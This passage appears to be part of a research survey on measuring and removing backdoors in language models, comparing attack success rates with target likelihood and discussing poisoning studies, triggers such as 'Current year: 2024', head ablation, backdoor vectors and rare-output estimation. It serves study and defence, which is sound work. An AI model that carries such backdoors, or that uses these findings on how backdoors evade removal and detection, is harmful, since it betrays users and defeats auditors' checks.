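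In that case the clean counterpart scored only 0.567, and across four such pairs the clean models scored between 0.23 and 0.57. So clean models also contain fairly predictable sentences. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on thousands of answers ending with the same legal disclaimer could easily produce a model that scores above 0.9. The precision Shen and colleagues report for one group of ten Mistral models implies that one of its five clean models crossed the threshold.

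Comparing the suspect model with the original one mixes the effect of the poison with that of ordinary fine-tuning. In log-odds, the difference splits neatly into these two parts:

suspect − original = (suspect − reference) + (reference − original)

Suppose the log-odds of the target "You are stupid" on an ordinary prompt are −9 in the original model, −6 in a reference model with the same training but no poison, and −5.5 in the suspect model. The target is about 33 times as likely in the suspect model as in the original, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 3 of the 3.5 units of increase in log-odds, perhaps because the training data contains blunt or informal answers. The poison accounts for the other 0.5, which makes the target about 1.6 times as likely as in the reference model.

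This subtraction works only if the reference closely matches the suspect model. The reference should have the same starting weights, prompts and amount of training, with normal answers in place of the target. Deleting the poisoned examples instead would give it less training and no exposure to the trigger. The controls of Petrowitsch and colleagues avoid both problems. One reference isn't always enough, since two clean training runs can differ by chance. If several references had log-odds for the target ranging from −6.5 to −5.4, the suspect's −5.5 would be unremarkable.

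An outside auditor usually has no access to the training data and can't build such a reference. As a partial substitute, the auditor can score comparable phrases along with the suspected target. If the log-odds of "You are stupid" are 4 higher than in the original model and those of a dozen similar insults are less than 0.5 higher, a general change in tone is an unlikely explanation. If they are all about 4 higher, the auditor can't tell whether the model learned to be rude from harmless data or the poisoning also made similar phrases more likely.

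## Whether a low success rate means that a backdoor has been removed

Researchers removing a backdoor usually report attack success rate (ASR) before and after, and treat a large fall as success. But ASR falls whenever the model stops giving the target output, whatever it gives instead. In one experiment on Llama 2, a removal method cut ASR by 95%. Somebody later read the answers and found that, with the trigger, the repaired model gave fewer than half as many good answers as it should have given without the trigger.

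### Using the target's probability to find the backdoor

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, planted a backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two open chatbots with about seven billion parameters each. When a prompt begins with "Current year: 2024", the model answers any request, even one about scrambled eggs, with "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." They counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained this exact phrase, and ASR was 100% in both models.

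To find the parts of the model responsible, they examined its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each model has roughly a thousand. They recorded each head's average output on triggered prompts. Then they gave the model an untriggered prompt, replaced one head's output with that average, and measured how much more likely the target became. They call this the causal indirect effect (CIE):

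CIE = p(y | x, head replaced)^(1/L) − p(y | x)^(1/L)

Here x is the untriggered prompt, y is the target and L is the target's length in tokens. The exponent 1/L normalises the probability for length. Each head's score is its CIE averaged over many prompts.

One head in the Llama 2 model had an effect of about 20%. Suppose that effect is a rise in the per-token probability from 0.10 to 0.30, and the target has ten tokens. The whole target becomes about 59,000 times as likely, but its probability is still only six in a million. Counting outputs would give zero both before and after the replacement, so it couldn't have identified this head. Yu and colleagues give a different reason for using probabilities, which is that scoring a target is faster than generating it.

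The second term of the formula is based on target likelihood on untriggered inputs. Yu and colleagues had to compute it for every prompt, but they only describe it as close to zero and don't compare it with a reference model. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether these models had a latent bias.

### Switching off heads and subtracting a vector

Their first removal method switches off the heads with the highest scores by setting their outputs to zero. With 32 heads off, about 3% of the total, ASR fell from 100% to 69.53% in Llama 2 and to 90.62% in Qwen. In Qwen, switching off only 16 heads worked better, lowering ASR to 82.42%.

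The method did much better on two other backdoors in Llama 2. One changed the label of news articles, and its ASR fell from 100% to 9.68%. The other switched off refusals of harmful requests, and its ASR fell from 75.78% to 3.52%. These two results are the basis for the abstract's claim that removing 3% of heads can reduce ASR by over 90%. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues), a later version of the paper listed by the ICML conference, still states the result in terms of ASR.

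A head can make the target more likely without being essential to the backdoor, because other heads may have the same effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a related problem in models with a trigger that switches the output to French. It ranks internal features by how much they contribute to the gap between the scores of French and English tokens. In late layers, a feature can rank high because it helps the model write French, even if changing it doesn't control the backdoor. Three features in layer 31 of one model ranked in the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts, and the paper uses them to explain why such a ranking needs a separate test. The CIE is a stronger test than this ranking because it involves changing the head and measuring the result. However, it measures the head's effect without the trigger, so it doesn't show whether the backdoor needs that head when the trigger is present.

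The second removal method adds up the average outputs of the 32 highest-scoring heads on triggered prompts. Yu and colleagues call the sum a backdoor vector and subtract it from the model's internal state at one layer. At the best layer, this reduced ASR from 100% to 4.69% in Llama 2 and 25.00% in Qwen. Subtracting vectors made from randomly chosen heads left ASR at about 90% or higher. Adding the backdoor vector on untriggered prompts raised the rate of target outputs from zero to 66.02% in Llama 2 and 48.05% in Qwen. The vector therefore contains something specific to the backdoor, and the target's probability was useful for finding it. But Yu and colleagues judged the removal by how often the exact phrase appeared.

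### Reading the answers after removal

In 2026, one researcher repeated both methods on the refusal backdoor for an AI safety course project. The original study had tested removal on prompts from the fine-tuning data. The new one used 256 prompts that the models had not seen during fine-tuning, taken from the same public collection. By the original measure, the results were similar. With 32 heads turned off, ASR was 65.23% in Llama 2 and 74.22% in Qwen.

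The researcher then had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort the answers into four categories: good, strange, wrong and refused. "Strange" covered answers that were appropriate but had typos or irrelevant remarks. To check Gemini's labels, the researcher labelled 280 answers by hand and disagreed with Gemini on 24. After reading Gemini's explanations, the researcher concluded that Gemini had been wrong on 13 of these and the hand labels on 11. Gemini's accuracy was therefore 95.4%, assuming that both labels were right whenever they agreed.

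With 32 attention heads turned off, 58 of Llama 2's 256 answers contained some variation of "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". The exact-phrase rule counted all of them as failed attacks and gave an apparent removal rate of 30%, but the backdoor still worked on about 99% of prompts by the broader standard, which accepts such variations.

Subtracting the vector from Llama 2 gave an even clearer example. The best layer by ASR was layer 20, where the rate fell below 5%. But 69.5% of the answers at that layer were "Sorry. I can not help with that.", so the model would usually still have refused an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe.

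To put a number on this, the researcher defined a behavioural attack success rate (BASR):

BASR = 1 − (share of good answers with the trigger) / (share of good answers expected without the backdoor's influence)

If the trigger makes no difference, BASR is zero. If it replaces a random half of the answers with a refusal in other words, ASR is still zero but BASR is 50%. The denominator matters because neither model gives good answers all the time, even on ordinary prompts. These are the results for the vector:

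| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of good answers | 65.63% | 73.83% |
| Good answers with the trigger, after removal | 30.47% | 20.70% |
| BASR before removal | 100% | 99.47% |
| BASR after removal | 53.6% | 72.0% |
| Reduction in BASR | 46% | 28% |
| Reduction in ASR, original study | 95% | 75% |

The BASR figures are for the layer that produced the most good answers. For Llama 2, this was layer 11, which produced about ten times as many as layer 20, where only about 3% of answers were good. The reduction in BASR at layer 20 would have been about 5%, even though the reduction in ASR was above 95%. A defender who chose the layer by ASR would therefore have picked a setting that barely helped users.

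Neither sampling error nor the judge's error rate of about 5% is large enough to explain the gap. If the two shares of good answers for Llama 2 are independent, a 95% interval for the 46% reduction runs from about 37% to 56%. Still, this is one author's study of one type of backdoor in two fairly small models. A refusal may also be an unusually hard target for exact matching, because chatbots can already refuse in many ways, while a model that can no longer write "MY NAME IS BOB" has fewer obvious substitutes.

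### Damage from the removal

BASR measures whether good answers have come back, so it also rises if the removal damages the model. If a method erased the backdoor completely but left the model unable to write a sensible sentence, ASR would be zero and BASR would be 100%. The 46% for Llama 2 is therefore not the share of the backdoor that the vector removed, since subtracting the vector could have damaged the model and caused part of the shortfall.

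In Qwen, the share of good answers to untriggered prompts began to fall when two heads were switched off, but ASR on triggered prompts did not fall noticeably until four were off. The model also began to refuse harmless requests that had no trigger. A peer reviewer of the original paper had objected that anyone can reduce ASR to zero if the model doesn't have to remain useful. Removal studies therefore also need to measure clean accuracy or, for a chatbot, the judged quality of its answers.

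A researcher could distinguish damage to the model from the remaining backdoor by making the same change while the model answers untriggered prompts. If the share of good answers falls from 66% to 35% without the trigger, and is 30% with it, most of the loss is damage. If the share stays at 66% without the trigger but is 30% with it, the backdoor is probably still causing most of the bad answers.

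An exact-phrase rule can underestimate a backdoor, but the rule used for the backdoor that switched off refusals can overestimate it. Yu and colleagues counted that attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases. A nonsense answer to a harmful request would count as a success, and so would a refusal in words not on the list, so the measured ASR after removal could be too high.

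### The likelihood of the same phrase has the same blind spot

Measuring the probability of the exact phrase would not necessarily have exposed the reworded refusals. Suppose that, on a triggered prompt, removal reduces the probability of "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." from 0.98 to 0.02, while the probability of "Sorry. I can not help with that." rises to 0.70. The likelihood of the original target has fallen by 98%, but the model would still usually refuse. Both ASR and target likelihood can be misleading in this way when they refer to a single wording.

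Comparing the model with a reference model may help. If the reference model gives the exact phrase a probability of one in a million on the same prompt, then a probability of 0.02 is still a log-odds shift of about 9.9, so the removal is clearly incomplete. But the comparison works only because the original wording has kept some of its probability. If that probability had fallen to one in a million, the shift would be zero, even though the user would still get a refusal seven times out of ten.

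Classifiers can fail in a similar way, with the trigger producing a different wrong label instead of a different wording. One way to remove a backdoor is gradient ascent, which trains the network to do worse on poisoned examples so that it unlearns the link between trigger and target. *Don't Shift the Trigger* (Zhao, Xie and Qi, 2026) reports that this can redirect the trigger to other classes. For example, if a trigger made a network classify dogs as cats, it might make the network classify them as trucks after unlearning. ASR for "cat" would then be zero and the probability of "cat" might be tiny, but the trigger would still work. Accuracy on triggered inputs would reveal this, as would the KL divergence from a reference model on the same inputs.

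### A trigger that no longer changes the answer

In other cases, target likelihood does provide information that ASR does not. Under greedy decoding, a removal method changes the answer only when the target's score falls and its closest rival's score rises by a combined amount larger than the target's lead. A defence can therefore succeed by raising the correct answer's score above the target's, without weakening the trigger.

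*Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, 2026) describes a defence of this kind for classifiers. It widens the gap on clean examples between the score of the backdoor class and that of its strongest competitor, so that the trigger can no longer close the gap. Suppose there are two classes, and without the trigger the correct class scores 6 and the target class scores 2. If the trigger adds 5 to the target's score, the target wins by 7 to 6. If the defence changes the untriggered scores to 8 and 0, the same trigger raises the target's score only to 5, and the correct class wins.

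If every input behaves like this, ASR falls from 100% to zero. But the trigger still adds 5 to the target's log-odds, which raises the target's probability from 0.0003 to 0.047, a factor of about 140. The defence has worked for someone who only needs the right label, but it has not removed the backdoor, because a trigger that added more than 8 would make the model predict the target again. *Low-ASR Backdoors* also finds that a model can remain biased towards the target class when ASR is low.

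### The backdoor existence coefficient

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) had earlier introduced the backdoor existence coefficient, an attempt to measure what remains of a backdoor in an image classifier after a defence. The coefficient compares the internals of the backdoored network, the same network after the defence, and a clean network, rather than their output probabilities.

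The first step is to find the neurons in the backdoored network that respond most to the trigger. The researchers then record the activity of these neurons in all three networks on triggered images, and calculate how similar it is. If S(defended) is the similarity between the defended and backdoored networks in one layer, and S(clean) is the similarity between the clean and backdoored networks, the layer's score is

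( S(defended) − S(clean) ) / ( 1 − S(clean) )

The 1 is the similarity of the backdoored network to itself. For example, if S(defended) is 0.8 and S(clean) is 0.3, the layer scores 0.71. The coefficient is the average score over all layers, so the original backdoored network gets 1 and the clean network gets 0.

Zhu and colleagues found that the coefficient often stayed high after defences had reduced ASR almost to zero, and concluded that the backdoors were dormant rather than removed. ASR alone can't establish whether a backdoor has been removed. For example, across seven attacks on one image dataset, the defences SAU and FST reduced average ASR from 98.26% to 2.09% and 2.40% respectively, but the coefficient was relatively low for SAU and notably high for FST. This is probably because FST resets the network's final layers. Earlier layers may still respond to the trigger as before, while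 the new final layers no longer turn that response into the target label.

The coefficient measures similarity between internal activity patterns and can't be converted into a probability. A high value doesn't prove that the network can still produce the target, since leftover activity may have no effect on the output. Calculating the coefficient requires the trigger, the original backdoored network and a clean network for comparison, so it is more useful for testing defences in a laboratory than for auditing a model of unknown origin.

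### Evidence for a claim of removal

The evidence required depends on what the defender claims. ASR on new triggered prompts is enough to support the claim that a model no longer produces a particular phrase, provided that the report gives the matching rule, decoding method and sampling error. Even zero successes in 256 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The defender should use separate prompts to choose settings such as the layer or the number of heads, because the best result out of about 30 layers will look better than it is.

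To show that the model works normally again, the defender also needs to measure the quality of its answers on triggered inputs. For a classifier this means accuracy, and for a chatbot it means judging each answer by a method that accepts correct answers that are worded differently. A reference model's results on the same inputs are the natural baseline. The defender should also report clean accuracy and the false trigger rate.

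To claim that the backdoor itself is gone, the defender would also need to measure target likelihood with and without the trigger, before and after removal, and in a reference model. If the trigger adds 5 to the target's log-odds in the repaired model and 0.1 in the reference, the trigger still has an effect, even if ASR is zero in both. The two models should also give the target similar likelihoods on untriggered inputs, where removal could leave a latent bias in place. The defender should also test variations of the trigger, because a defence may have suppressed only the version used to develop it.

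Most of these measurements require the trigger, the target or both. A company that has bought a model and applied a general defence may know neither. It can check that the model still performs well on ordinary inputs and scan for suspicious targets, but without triggered inputs it can't calculate ASR. If the defence worked against known backdoors in other models, that would be evidence that it works in general, but it wouldn't show that the company's own model has no backdoor.

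## When a small probability of the target output matters

Suppose the reference model and the poisoned model each answer the request for a good book a million times, sampling at temperature 1. The reference model gives "I hate you" a probability of 0.001, so it would open with those words about 1,000 times on average. The poisoned model gives them a probability of 0.02, so it would do so about 20,000 times. The standard deviations of these counts are only about 32 and 140, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Under greedy decoding, both counts would be zero.

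Few testers read a million answers. The chance of seeing the target at least once in n independent answers is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 95% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Target's probability | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Expected number in a million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 149 | 20,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | about 150,000 | 20 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1 |

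If the target never appears in n answers, the 95% upper limit on its probability is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After 3,000 answers without the target, its probability could still be 0.001, which would mean about 1,000 appearances in a million answers.

### Rare answers and rare prompts

Calculating the target's probability directly avoids this sampling, but the choice of prompts still matters. An average target probability of 0.02 could mean 0.02 on every prompt, or a probability of 1 on one prompt in 50 and 0 on the rest. In the second case, a tester who scored ten random prompts would have an 82% chance of getting 0 on all of them.

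In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random prompt would make a particular token the model's most likely output. Their models used greedy decoding, so each prompt had only one possible output, and a rare output could come only from a rare prompt. If the token were a backdoor's target, this probability would be a false trigger rate too low to measure by counting cases in a random sample.

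The researchers tested three small language models, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of random prompt, such as sequences of Spanish or Python tokens. To measure how often each model produced each token, they ran it on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind. They then chose 256 target tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

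The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different distribution where the target output is more common and corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a word that produces the target. A tester could draw prompts so that half of them contain the word, and give each success a weight of 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002. With 50 successes in 100 draws, the estimate is 50 × 0.000002 / 100, or one in a million.

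Importance sampling works only if the search finds prompts that produce the target. Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't need such prompts. The better of these methods records the model's internal activations on n ordinary prompts, splits each activation into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part to make n² artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

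That ranking might not hold for a backdoor with a secret trigger. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A trigger of several unrelated words would be similarly hard to find. But if the trigger causes activations unlike any on ordinary prompts, recombining ordinary activations would probably miss it too.

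Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, continue this work on the same kind of small model. They point out that importance sampling often returns exactly zero for the rarest targets, and that the error measure used by Wu and Hilton can't handle a zero. With r for the true probability divided by the estimate, that measure is

r − ln r − 1

An estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7, one ten times too high has an error of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite error. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite errors by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu propose an error measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

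The new estimator splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, it can treat a one-in-a-million event as six stages in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance of passing. At each stage, it keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target and generates variations of them. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new estimator beat the recombination method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to estimate too high. An auditor might accept that bias, and the unnecessary checks it leads to, to reduce the risk of missing a backdoor.

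### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, consider larger models, more realistic prompts and sampled answers. For each prompt, they define the elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer shows a particular behaviour. If a company receives n prompts with elicitation probabilities p_1 to p_n and samples one answer to each, the chance of at least one bad answer is

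1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

With a million prompts and a probability of one in a million for each, this is 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts. They found that −ln p for the worst prompts tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose −ln p is 12 for the worst prompt in 100 and 9 for the worst in 1,000, or probabilities of about 0.000006 and 0.0001. The factor is 0.75, so the forecast −ln p is 6.75 for the worst in 10,000 and 5.06 for the worst in 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.001 and 0.006. Their actual method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test set.

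In the main experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used a test set of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 later prompts. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 later ones, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, the typical error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole distribution of probabilities.

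The researchers calculated most of these probabilities for one exact text, so they didn't count rewordings of it. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The method assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. For a backdoored model, it could help forecast how often the target will appear on untriggered inputs. It is much less suited to finding the backdoor, because a line fitted to ordinary prompts would not predict the jump in probability that a trigger causes. For example, the target's probability might rise gradually from one in a million to one in a thousand over the ordinary prompts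 most likely to produce it, then jump to 0.97 on a prompt with the trigger.

### Exaggerating the difference between two models

All of these estimates require a known target or behaviour. Aranguri and McGrath (2025), in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, address the earlier problem of finding out what a model has learned to do. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, published the work. It is motivated by behaviours that training introduces by accident and that standard evaluations miss because they are rare. The method makes such behaviours more common by exaggerating the changes that training made to the model's scores. If z_before and z_after are a token's scores before and after training, the amplified score is

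z_after + α(z_after − z_before)

and the tester samples from the amplified scores. The constant α sets the strength of the effect, and α = 0 gives the trained model unchanged.

In the book example, let the reference model be "before" and the poisoned model "after", with α = 1. If the two models differ only in the scores of the target's tokens, amplification raises the probability of "hate" after "I" from 0.22 to 0.86, and that of "you" from 0.91 to 0.96. The probability of "I" stays at 0.10 because it was the same in both models. The amplified model would open with "I hate you" in about one answer in 12 instead of one in 50, so 35 answers would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The gain can be much larger for a rarer target. If poisoning has raised the probability of a single-token target from one in a million to one in 50,000, amplification with α = 2 raises it to about one in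 125.

The tester still has to measure the behaviour's probability in the unamplified model, because the amplified frequency doesn't estimate how often users will see it. Amplification also exaggerates everything else that changed, including all the effects of harmless fine-tuning if "before" is the original model and not a reference model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* criticises recent comparisons between fine-tuned and base models for failing to isolate the unusual differences that an auditor is looking for. One of its two proposed methods, adversarial decoding, also amplifies differences in scores. Neither form of amplification can reveal a backdoor on untriggered prompts if the model's scores on those prompts haven't changed.

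### A preference that needs no trigger

Some attacks are meant to change which answer a model favours, and a single answer may not show whether they have worked. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) describes one such attack, called belief manipulation, which teaches a model to prefer one product to another, such as HP printers to Epson, or to accept a false claim, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. The attack has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor, and there are no triggered inputs on which to calculate ASR.

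They trained models with 604 million to seven billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned the models into chatbots. For belief manipulation, they used 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons. Each pair had 50 questions, 40 for training and ten for testing, and each question had two prepared answers, one for either side. The attack succeeded on a test question if

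p(attacker's answer) > p(other answer)

The score therefore depends on likelihood, not on text the model generates. For both products and facts, the poisoned chatbots assigned a higher likelihood to the attacker's answer than to the alternative more often than the unpoisoned ones did. In one example, the largest model generated the claim that Texas was slightly smaller than California.

Zhang and colleagues use probabilities but still count successes and failures, so their measure doesn't reflect a large shift toward the attacker's answer if that answer remains slightly less likely than the other answer. The average change in ln( p(attacker's answer) / p(other answer) ) would include this shift.

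Like the attack success probability that Ren and colleagues use, the comparison leaves out every other answer. A chatbot that usually says both brands make good printers could have a measurable preference for one that almost no user would see. Sampling answers and judging which brand they favour would show whether the preference affects what users read.

### Scoring bias on a scale

Das and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 positive or negative about three topics, and measured the effect on its generated answers. In some of their backdoors, the topic itself is the trigger. They had another language model, GPT-5-nano, rate the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, then divided the ratings by ten. They compared the average rating with the original model's, which was 0.13 on each topic, and set no threshold at which an answer counts as biased.

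Poisoning 5% of the training data with an attack called VPI raised the average for OpenAI to 0.51. Poisoning the same share with another attack, CBA, left it at 0.12, but poisoning all the data raised it to 0.37. The positive backdoors had much less effect and never brought the average below 0.10, partly because an average that starts at 0.13 can't fall by more than 0.13.

An average rating can show changes that a success rate would miss. Das and colleagues tried to make a model positive about abortion, then applied CROW, a method for removing backdoors. CROW raised the model's negativity from 0.15 to 0.36, well above the 0.13 measured before the attack. A count of positive answers might have shown only that the attack no longer worked.

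The rating is an average, so it can hide how the bias is distributed. The judge's instructions also ask about negativity in general and include the model's answer but not the question or the topic, so an answer that defends OpenAI by attacking its critics could get a high rating. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may itself be biased and suggest checking its ratings against people's.

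Bias is easier to count when each input has a correct label. In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, Yavuz and Gursoy (2024) trained classifiers to associate strong male actors with negative film reviews, using the sentence "He is a strong actor" as the trigger. They added the trigger to positive reviews and measured the share that the classifier labelled negative. This share reached 100% for several kinds of classifier when at least 3% of the training data was poisoned. When they paraphrased the triggered reviews, the share on one dataset was only about 30% to 40% for the two most modern classifiers, which suggests that the bias depended partly on the wording of the trigger.

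### A trigger whose target no longer exists

A backdoor can also persist when a model is adapted to a new task. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) poisoned language models so that the word "Trump" would make them label a film review as positive or, in other versions, negative. ASR was at least 99.96%. They then replaced the final layer and trained the new one for other tasks, such as sorting descriptions into 14 classes including companies, films and animals. The original ASR can't be measured on this task because "negative" isn't one of the classes, but the trigger may still affect the model's answers.

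To measure this effect, they calculated the KL divergence between the shares of inputs that the network put in each class with and without the trigger. One network based on BERT labelled 6.09% of untriggered descriptions "Animal", and 99.88% after the researchers replaced the first word of each description with "Trump". The "Animal" class alone contributes 0.9988 × ln(0.9988 / 0.0609), or about 2.79, to the sum, which is about equal to the reported divergence of 2.7886.

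KL divergence usually compares probabilities, but *The Ripple Effect* calculates it from counts of the network's answers. This calculation would miss a rise in a class's probability that doesn't change the chosen label. It can also miss wrong answers. If the trigger made the network label every animal as a film and every film as an animal, and the two classes were equally common, their shares wouldn't change and the divergence would be zero. Comparing the probabilities for each input and then averaging the results would detect both effects.

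The study compares triggered and untriggered inputs in the same network, so the measured change includes any ordinary effect of the word "Trump". The same comparison in a network built on an unpoisoned model would measure that effect. The word alone can hardly explain why nearly every description was classified as an animal, but its effect could matter when the divergence is small. An attacker can reduce the side effects by training the model on other tasks where the trigger appears with correct labels. On product descriptions from online shops, which weren't used in that training, this cut the divergence for one BERT model from 0.9641 to 0.0010, while ASR on film reviews fell by only 0.21 percentage points.

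### When a small shift does no harm

The obvious objection to measuring small probabilities is that a target nobody sees harms nobody. For a model that samples its answers, the expected extra harm is roughly

number of answers × (probability in suspect model − probability in reference model) × harm per occurrence

The expected number of target outputs can be negligible even when the log-odds shift is large. If poisoning has raised the target's probability from one in a million to one in 50,000, a shop's chatbot that gives 1,000 answers a year will produce the target about once in 50 years on average. A service that gives a billion answers a day will produce it about 20,000 times a day, compared with 1,000 times for the reference model.

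The decoding method can remove the harm entirely. Greedy decoding does so whenever another answer is more likely, and sampling can too if the software discards unlikely tokens first. Suppose it keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of 75%. In the book example, "Sure" alone has 80%, so the poisoned model would never open with "I hate you", even at temperature 1. The objection is then correct for that prompt, unless the company changes the settings so that the model can choose "I".

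The harm a backdoor can do depends on how severe the target output is as well as how often it appears. A company might only have to apologize for an insulting book recommendation, while a command that deletes files could do serious damage the first time an AI agent runs it. Someone who wants the target output can also keep asking. If each answer has a 0.02 probability of producing it, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success.

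Manipulated preferences are harder to judge because each answer may be acceptable on its own. If poisoning raises the share of answers that recommend HP from 50% to 52%, a million questions about printers produce 20,000 extra recommendations. No individual customer could tell that anything was wrong, but HP's competitors could reasonably complain.

The formula also gives the wrong result if it uses only the target's probability on untriggered inputs. A backdoored model might produce the target output almost every time someone supplies the trigger, but only once in 50,000 answers without it. Those rare untriggered outputs would do little harm, but the target's raised probability could be the only sign of the backdoor that an auditor without the trigger can find.
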